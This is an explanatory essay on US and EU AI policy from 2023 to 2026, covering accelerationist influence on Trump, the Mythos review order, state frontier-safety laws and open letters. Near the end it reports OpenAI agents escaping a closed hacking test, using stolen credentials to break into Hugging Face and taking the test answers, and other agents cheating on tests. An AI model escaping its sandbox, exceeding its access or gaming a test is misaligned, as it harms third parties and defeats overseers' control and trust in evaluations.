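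Techdirt writes that Trump changed his platform after the dinner. The investors may have influenced its wording, but they can't have given him the idea of cancelling Biden's executive order on AI, because at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 he had already promised to do so. Republicans were by then attacking the order as regulation and censorship. When Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, his party had wanted this for over a year. The investors had encouraged him, and e/acc had at most influenced their attitude.

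Horowitz also relayed Trump's view of AI: "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win". Horowitz found this refreshingly simple and took it as support. But Trump's fear of AI means he is not an accelerationist by conviction, and he may change his policy if he comes to fear something more than losing.

Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcaster who had held a fundraiser for him in San Francisco, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan joined the White House from Andreessen Horowitz. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, a Spanish guide to the three groups, reduces the history to one sentence, in which Andreessen's firm gave e/acc a manifesto and Sacks took it to the White House. The order of events is right, but the account overstates the online movement's influence. Sacks owed his post to his fundraising and his standing among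 investors, neither of which depended on Verdon's posts. O'Neill did join the administration, but as deputy health secretary.

The Bulwark compares the manifesto with Trump's second inaugural address, since both praise builders, pioneers and the frontier. The resemblance is weak evidence of the manifesto's influence, because American politicians were praising the frontier long before Silicon Valley existed.

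Vice President JD Vance brought the new policy to an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* reports that he also warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and that the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's joint declaration.

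The investors' influence is easier to see in Vance's speech to the summit. Vance had been a venture capitalist, and Andreessen had invested in his fund. He said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company, which is Andreessen's point about bootleggers. But he also made the standard Republican complaints about European regulation and online censorship, and his promise that AI would help workers rather than replace them came from his party's populists.

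The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 measures to speed up AI, including faster permits for data centres and support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen's June 2023 essay had discussed both open models and the race with China. The plan also directed a government centre to test advanced models for national-security risks, and called for research into how models work and how to control them, two long-standing interests of the risk-focused camp.

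### The fight over state laws

With Biden's order gone, the states became the main source of AI rules in America. Accelerationists and investors wanted Congress to override state rules with federal law, which is called pre-emption. The idea came from older deregulatory politics. In 2024 Adam Thierer, an analyst at the libertarian R Street Institute, had proposed a "learning period" in which states would hold off regulating AI. One of his models was a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access.

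In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the freeze to federal money for broadband. Sacks supported it, as did Andreessen Horowitz and several of the large AI companies. State attorneys general and Republican governors objected. So did Steve Bannon's allies, who saw it as a gift to technology companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was worried about children and musicians, agreed with Cruz on a shorter freeze, then backed out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

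The vote count exaggerates the opposition. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, Cruz's side was going to lose, and Cruz himself voted with the majority. But the vote showed that the investors could not keep their own party united. They had found it much easier to persuade one president than a Senate whose members were under pressure from governors, parents and country musicians.

After an attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed, the accelerationists went back to the president, and Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force on state AI laws, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The task force could sue states, and the order also threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though, so the administration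 had to persuade judges one case at a time.

By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Members of both parties had also circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state laws and create federal rules in their place. The freeze proposed in 2025 had included no replacement rules. By the end of August, Congress had passed neither the freeze nor the draft bill.

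### Mythos and the May reversal

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into software that the company decided not to release it publicly. It gave the model to selected companies first so they could repair their systems. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model found. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

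The White House drafted an order asking companies to let the government examine such models for up to 90 days before release. The scheme was voluntary and had no penalties. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had already invited chief executives to the ceremony. According to Lee's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (2026), Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, passed on Silicon Valley's objections by telephone in the hours before the signing. Trump called it off, saying the order might be too burdensome.

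Lee, a lawyer, concluded on 29 May that the administration's dislike of regulation had outweighed the evidence from Mythos. Four days later Trump signed an almost identical order. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the signed order shortened the review period to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the people officials had to consult.

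The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and works with officials to choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

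Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer", because companies could comply without delaying a release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that he also said officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with big jumps in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not to every new version. Dean Ball, who had helped to draft the AI Action Plan, thought the concession very small. Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes him calling the order a significant loss for the "Sacks/accelerationist wing".

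Ball disliked the order for practical reasons. Most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance, so they wouldn't know whether the model they were training was covered. He also doubted that intelligence agencies could make a model any safer in 30 days. Neil Chilson, another critic of AI regulation, noticed that the government had no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was covered or which partners could have it. Officials could use this to favour some companies over others.

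### Licences after all

Ten days after the signing, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick used export-control law, so the promise of no licensing in Trump's order didn't stop him. That night Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

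Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited only laws on exporting civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic believed officials had found a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from doing cybersecurity work. The company argued that if the government treated every narrow flaw this way, no leading company could release anything.

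Thierer suspected another motive. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he described a "vibe shift" in an administration whose first priority was apparently "taking down Anthropic". He had some grounds for this, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over how the armed forces could use its AI, and the company had sued.

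A grudge may explain how roughly officials treated Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why they soon restricted OpenAI too, which was on much better terms with them. Altman wrote on 2 June that the new order "gets the balance right". Three weeks later he told his staff that the government would approve early customers for GPT-5.6 one at a time, and OpenAI could launch with only about 20, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*. One of the two White House offices that requested this, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had helped to write the AI Action Plan.

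Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

### Why some accelerationists felt betrayed

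Biden's order had required developers to report to the government, but it had not let officials choose the developers' customers. Investors who had backed Trump to get rid of that order now faced a government that could shut down a model overnight. 404 Media put the complaint in a headline that called Trump a "decel president".

The investors were quieter than the headline implies. Techdirt found no protest from Andreessen or Horowitz in late June, and Sacks was still defending the June order as an improvement. The public objections came mainly from policy analysts such as Ball, Chilson and Thierer, whose arguments against government discretion would apply under any president. Investors with business before the administration had good reason to complain in private, so their public silence doesn't prove they were content.

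Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues that opponents of regulation had assumed AI would never become powerful enough to threaten national security, and that Mythos made their position untenable. This description fits Andreessen's version of accelerationism much better than Verdon's, which always assumed that AI would become extremely powerful. In 2024 Horowitz compared regulating AI to outlawing cars because someone might one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour. By April 2026 Anthropic had built Mythos, which somewhat resembled the car in his comparison, and was refusing to sell it.

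AI safety advocates had predicted that powerful models would force governments to act, and Transformer, whose main funder is on the risk-focused side, treats the order as vindicating them. But the order covers hacking and contains nothing about AI escaping human control. The administration had adopted part of the risk-focused camp's programme for conventional security reasons. The camp's clearest contribution was indirect. Its members had founded Anthropic, which chose to hold Mythos back and tell the public why.

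By August, accelerationists asking for "light-touch" rules were still competing for Trump's attention with others pressing security concerns, according to The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?*. The White House announced it had finished the voluntary testing framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

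The investors did better on open models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter calling for wider use of open-weight models. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including venture capital firms, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Cheap open models were still too weak at hacking to fall under the June order, so for the moment their makers did not face the 30-day review.

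## How company safety commitments became state and European law

By the summer of 2026 the White House had shown that it could hold back an AI model with a letter, but Congress had passed no law on what companies must do before releasing one. Three American states and the European Union had passed such laws. Their rules build on a commitment that companies first made voluntarily, to have specified safeguards in place before going any further with a model that shows a dangerous capability.

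Under a policy of this kind, a company commits in advance to what it will do if tests show that a model could, for example, guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It will not release the model until it can block such requests and protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. The idea suited a divided field because people did not have to agree on when such capabilities would arrive. Even a sceptic who thought they never would could sign up, expecting the restrictions never to apply.

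### The first promises

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a definition of such policies on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published the first one. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says a developer should specify what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when "it would be too dangerous to continue deploying AI systems" or making them more capable. METR had been advising several parties on such policies before it published the definition, so the dates don't settle who thought of the idea first.

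Anthropic's policy defined four AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last, according to the introductory site AISafety.info. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic singled out its commitment to pause scaling or "delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but could not meet the safety procedures for that model's level. It also welcomed the British government's promotion of the same approach around the time of the Bletchley summit.

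The online community debated whether this was enough. In the forum post *RSPs are pauses done right*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger complained that calls for a pause were nebulous, whereas these policies offered something concrete, "evaluation-gated scaling". METR itself did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough and described the policies as a first step for worried companies to take on their own.

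Other companies followed, using their own terms. OpenAI sorted capabilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind used the term "Critical Capability Levels". *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits all three companies with firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards are missing. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed a common version. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish their frameworks before the next summit, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Several missed the publication deadline.

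Every company still set its own thresholds, judged its own results and could rewrite the policy. Mengesha notes that Anthropic later allowed itself to lower a required safeguard if another developer passed the same capability threshold without that safeguard. This is understandable when companies are competing, but it means the least careful company can weaken the others' commitments.

### From promise to statute

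California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He presented it as a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

The bill went well beyond those commitments (text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep the model off the market if that risk remained. The legislature passed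 the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended openness, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers (AI Safety Newsletter, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*). Within weeks Wiener had rewritten another of his bills, SB 53, around those recommendations (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). It passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

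In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislators observe that the major developers have already "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as best practice, but that not all of them report enough. The law therefore requires each large developer to write, publish and follow such a framework. It must cover "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities and "applying mitigations" based on the results. Because the lawmakers named their source in the statute, there is better evidence that the companies' voluntary frameworks shaped this law than there is for most claims of influence on AI policy.

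New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) drew first on California's SB 1047 and then on its SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembles SB 1047. Both bills include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" in their definition of a reportable incident, and both forbid a release that carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators replace most of it. The replacement, New York State Senate (2026), repeats SB 53's definitions and its finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word.

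Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act also uses California's definitions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. The shared definitions fit the second description better.

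The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires risk tiers and a description of the "mitigations Signatories would need to implement once each systemic risk tier is reached".

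Under the chapter, companies also estimate when their models will pass the next tier, and they may give probability distributions or aggregate forecasts. People on the online forums had long made forecasts of this kind. There were also personal links. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the three working groups named on the chapter, and one vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, worked at a think tank that had begun inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford. But companies and many other groups commented on the drafts, so the names don't show who wrote which clause.

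### Who is covered, and for what

All these texts use computing power to define which models they cover, measured by the number of additions and multiplications performed in training. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. SB 1047 also set rules for computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, the smallest such cluster would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours and the American one in just under 12 days.

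President Biden's 2023 executive order used a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as Longterm Wiki's *New York RAISE Act* notes. Trump revoked the order, but the states kept the threshold.

A company can estimate how much computing it will use before training, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But the number of operations measures effort, and better methods get more capability out of each operation. A developer can also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. RAISE as passed covered distilled models if their computing cost more than $5 million, but none of the three state laws now mentions them. California's legislature conceded in SB 53's findings that smaller models may become dangerous and need a further law.

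| Text | Who is covered | Threshold | Catastrophe | Report due | Maximum penalty | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100m to train, or over $10m to fine-tune | 10²⁶; 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning | Mass casualties, $500m in damage, or comparable harm | 72 hours | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | State could seek damages, including punitive damages |
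| RAISE as passed | Developers that have spent over $100m on training frontier models | 10²⁶, plus some distilled models | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1bn in damage | 72 hours | $10m, then $30m | No damages or private suits |
| SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500m in revenue | 10²⁶ | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn in damage | 15 days | $1m per violation | No damages for harm |
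| RAISE as amended (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | 10²⁶ | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m | No damages or private suits |
| Illinois (from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in SB 53 | 10²⁶ | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m | No damages or private suits |
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society; no figure | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches | 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | None in the Code |

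The three state laws also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The American definitions count only certain causes of catastrophe: help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits with little or no human oversight. SB 53 added a cause missing from SB 1047's definition of harm, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This put the fear that Yudkowsky had argued over on SL4 into Californian law, though in a weaker bill than the one Newsom vetoed. The law's threshold of 50 deaths is also far below extinction.

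### What disappeared, and who removed it

The largest loss was the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was in both SB 1047 and RAISE as passed. SB 53 instead requires a developer to describe in a framework how it "approaches" the decision to release a model, and then to follow that framework. SB 53 therefore permits a release if the developer's framework permits it. The developer can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's final version of RAISE is slightly firmer because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject.

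Much else went between the two Californian bills:

- the duty to be able to shut a model down;
- the yearly audit, which Illinois later revived;
- checks by cloud companies on customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model;
- a state board that would have approved changes to the computing threshold. Under SB 53 a department only recommends changes to the legislature.

Protection for whistleblowers also shrank. SB 1047 covered all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

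For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's limit. But that fine applied only if a violation had caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 allows its $1 million fine before any harm occurs, for a missing report, a misleading statement or a failure to follow the company's own safety framework. A rich company may not fear the fine, though a state lawsuit over a safety promise could damage its reputation more than the fine would hurt its finances.

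Wiener weakened SB 1047 before it reached Newsom by accepting amendments in August 2024, many of them from Anthropic. One amendment removed the state's power to fine a company for poor safety practices before any harm or imminent threat. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The law firm Pillsbury had made a similar point about the bill's scope.

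Governor Kathy Hochul was decisive in New York. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and she proposed scaling it back after lobbying by the technology industry (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Her agreement with the legislators used much of California's text in place of the bill's own but kept the 72-hour deadline (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

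In a September 2026 article republished by the Hindustan Times, The Economist blames the cuts on opposition from groups such as Leading the Future. This political committee can spend unlimited sums on elections, and its supporters include OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The explanation is plausible for New York, but it can't explain the largest cuts in California, because the committee launched in August 2025, eleven months after Newsom's veto and a month after Wiener's rewrite.

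In return, New York's legislators got a final law that creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write new rules, including further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay for the office's work before they may operate a frontier model in the state. The office doesn't judge the model, so this isn't a licence, but the office has the staff and budget to expand the requirements.

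### Sponsors and objectors

The sponsors based their arguments on current evidence and comparisons with familiar technologies, and mostly didn't mention extinction. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE in the New York Senate, cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices, according to the State Senate press release *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. The release lists that OpenAI document and the *International AI Safety Report* among its sources. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning them, the Daily Herald reports. His Senate counterpart, Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of both AI's promise of curing disease and a responsibility to confront "catastrophic risks", according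 to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

Open-source developers objected most strongly to how SB 1047 treated copies of a model. A developer had to consider what strangers might do with its model, including fine-tuning it with less than a set amount of computing power. A company that published its model's weights would therefore have to answer for people it couldn't supervise. Llama 2's safety training had been removed cheaply, which showed why both sides cared. Safeguards on the original model do little good if others can remove them from copies, but the developer has no way to protect those copies.

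SB 1047's defenders could correctly reply that the shutdown duty reached only copies the developer controlled, and that hobbyists fell far below the $10 million fine-tuning threshold. But small developers depended on large companies continuing to give their models away, and cautious legal departments might have stopped them. SB 53 largely removes this problem because it applies only to whoever used enough computing power to train a frontier model, and does not make developers liable for what others do with copies.

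Start-ups complained about cost. Dario Amodei has pointed to the $500 million revenue threshold as a way of sparing small companies, but Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, replies that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from the burden, and warns that high compliance costs favour established companies. The statutes burden small companies less than this suggests. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but in all three states only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. A start-up that only builds on someone else's model has no duties under the statutes, though its contracts with larger customers may still require some compliance work.

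The revenue threshold has a different flaw, because a well-funded laboratory could train an enormous model and avoid most of the rules by selling nothing. RAISE as passed would have covered such a laboratory, because that version counted spending.

In Illinois the argument was about audits. TechNet, an industry group, feared that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The gap is real, because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and frontier AI safety has hardly any yet. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to write them. OpenAI and Anthropic still supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports. Companies that already have frameworks lose little when the law requires one, and their rivals have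 to meet the same requirement.

### Would anyone have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. According to The Economist, California's law did not apply because the break-in happened in an "evaluation phase" designed to elicit bad behaviour.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control of a model and tampering with or theft of its weights, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The break-in caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth could apply. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception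 must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The exception has a sensible purpose, since researchers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and a company that had to report each deception might run fewer tests. But it doesn't clearly cover this case. "This behavior" means deceiving the developer, and a test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed to bring that out. OpenAI could answer that its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, which is not the same as deceiving OpenAI. The Economist may well be right that no report was due, but the clause is more open to argument than the magazine suggests.

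California might still have learned of the break-in, though more slowly, from the confidential summaries that large developers must send the state, normally every three months. These summaries cover the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours. Its definition of a safety incident included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It had no exception for evaluations. RAISE as passed had nearly the same definition and the same deadline, but applied only to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. It would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, but she negotiated a replacement. The amended RAISE and the Illinois law use California's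 clause, and neither was in force in July.

The EU Code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the European AI Office, according to the law firm BCLP. A break-in by a company's own agents seems to fit that description. But another law firm, Latham & Watkins, notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, and it is uncertain how the duty applies to a model that is not yet on the European market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not take enforcement action until 2 August 2026. In America, Newsom vetoed one of the two texts most likely to have required a prompt report, and Hochul had the other replaced.

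### The sponsors ask for more

On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of the three state laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The signatories were Wiener from California, Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores from New York, and Didech and Edly-Allen from Illinois. The statement cited reports of agents that cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

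The legislators called on the leading laboratories to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, rather than asking for a stricter version of their own laws. The framework was to be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties", and the laboratories were to keep to it until progress on safety had overtaken the race for capability. The legislators wrote that it should not replace government action, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

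The sponsors had spent two years turning voluntary promises into law, and now they were asking companies for another voluntary promise. It would be stronger than the one Anthropic made in 2023, because it would bind rivals to the same terms and let outsiders check whether companies kept it. But the companies would probably need a federal antitrust waiver, which state legislators could not grant.

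## How open letters and resignations brought the extinction claim to a mass audience

On 8 September 2026, five days after the state legislators' joint statement, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September. People worried about AI had been trying to get that kind of attention since 2023, mostly with open letters. A letter can show that many people agree, or that people with the power to act do, but it is hard to show both because the people who could stop AI development are the least willing to sign a promise to stop it.

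### Four open statements

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the first of the four main statements, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. It raised the prospect of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but did not use the word "extinction". The letter cites the paper over which Timnit Gebru left Google, but Gebru dismissed the letter as sensational science fiction.

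No company paused in response to the letter, but its signatories included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper had explained why a machine with a harmless task might seek power. Ian Hogarth also signed, three months before he took over Britain's AI taskforce.

The second statement was a single sentence. David Krueger, an AI professor, had suggested that more people could agree on one sentence than on a letter. The statement, as given in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not specify who should do what, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could all sign it and continue their work.

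The organisers announced the statement on LessWrong in a post titled *Statement on AI Extinction*. They hoped it would bring the risk "further into the overton window", and they pointed out that Meta's executives had not signed. Rishi Sunak shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. Two years later, ControlAI's staff were still opening meetings with British lawmakers by showing the list of signatories, so the organisers got at least part of what they wanted. Critics asked why anyone who believed the statement would go on funding and building AI.

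Employees started to organise in June 2024, when current and former staff of the leading companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They too named human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI, but they demanded the freedom to speak openly about their concerns. In passages quoted by The Hill, they explained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, and that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal.

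In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went well beyond asking for a pause and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions extinction last, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) names signatories as different as Bannon, the musician will.i.am and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under two presidents. It does not name any of the three chief executives who signed in 2023.

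"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was an open letter that only employees of AI companies could sign. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

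| Statement | Danger named | Demand | Who signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | Academics, technologists, members of the public | 31,810 |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Extinction | None beyond making it a global priority | AI professors, heads of leading companies | Hundreds |
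| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Many, from economic obsolescence to extinction | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Scientists, celebrities, politicians of left and right, members of the public | 134,015 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI that designs its successors faster than people can understand or control | Build the means to slow down | Staff of AI companies | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August |

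The strength of the demands varied with who made them, rather than simply rising over time. The boldest, a ban, came from people who mostly had no power over AI companies, and the mildest came from people who ran or worked for them. But the 2026 statement was a bigger change than its cautious wording suggests. Amodei, who had rejected outsiders' 2023 call for the laboratories to stop, joined the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division in asking the government to make stopping possible.

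The first-day list of signatories, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), includes 533 Anthropic employees and 330 OpenAI employees, together about three quarters of the total. The signatories included Joe Carlsmith, who had set out the argument about power-seeking in six premises and now worked at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and now worked for OpenAI. Almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests that some employees still thought it risky to speak, even though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

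### The break-in at Hugging Face

The risk-focused camp had illustrated its argument with imaginary machines for twenty years before OpenAI supplied a real example in July 2026. According to OpenAI's disclosure, which Nolan summarises, two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model, were taking a hacking test in a closed environment. They found an unknown flaw that let them onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. METR, which investigated in August, thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

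Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that, about a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into real organisations' computers during tests.

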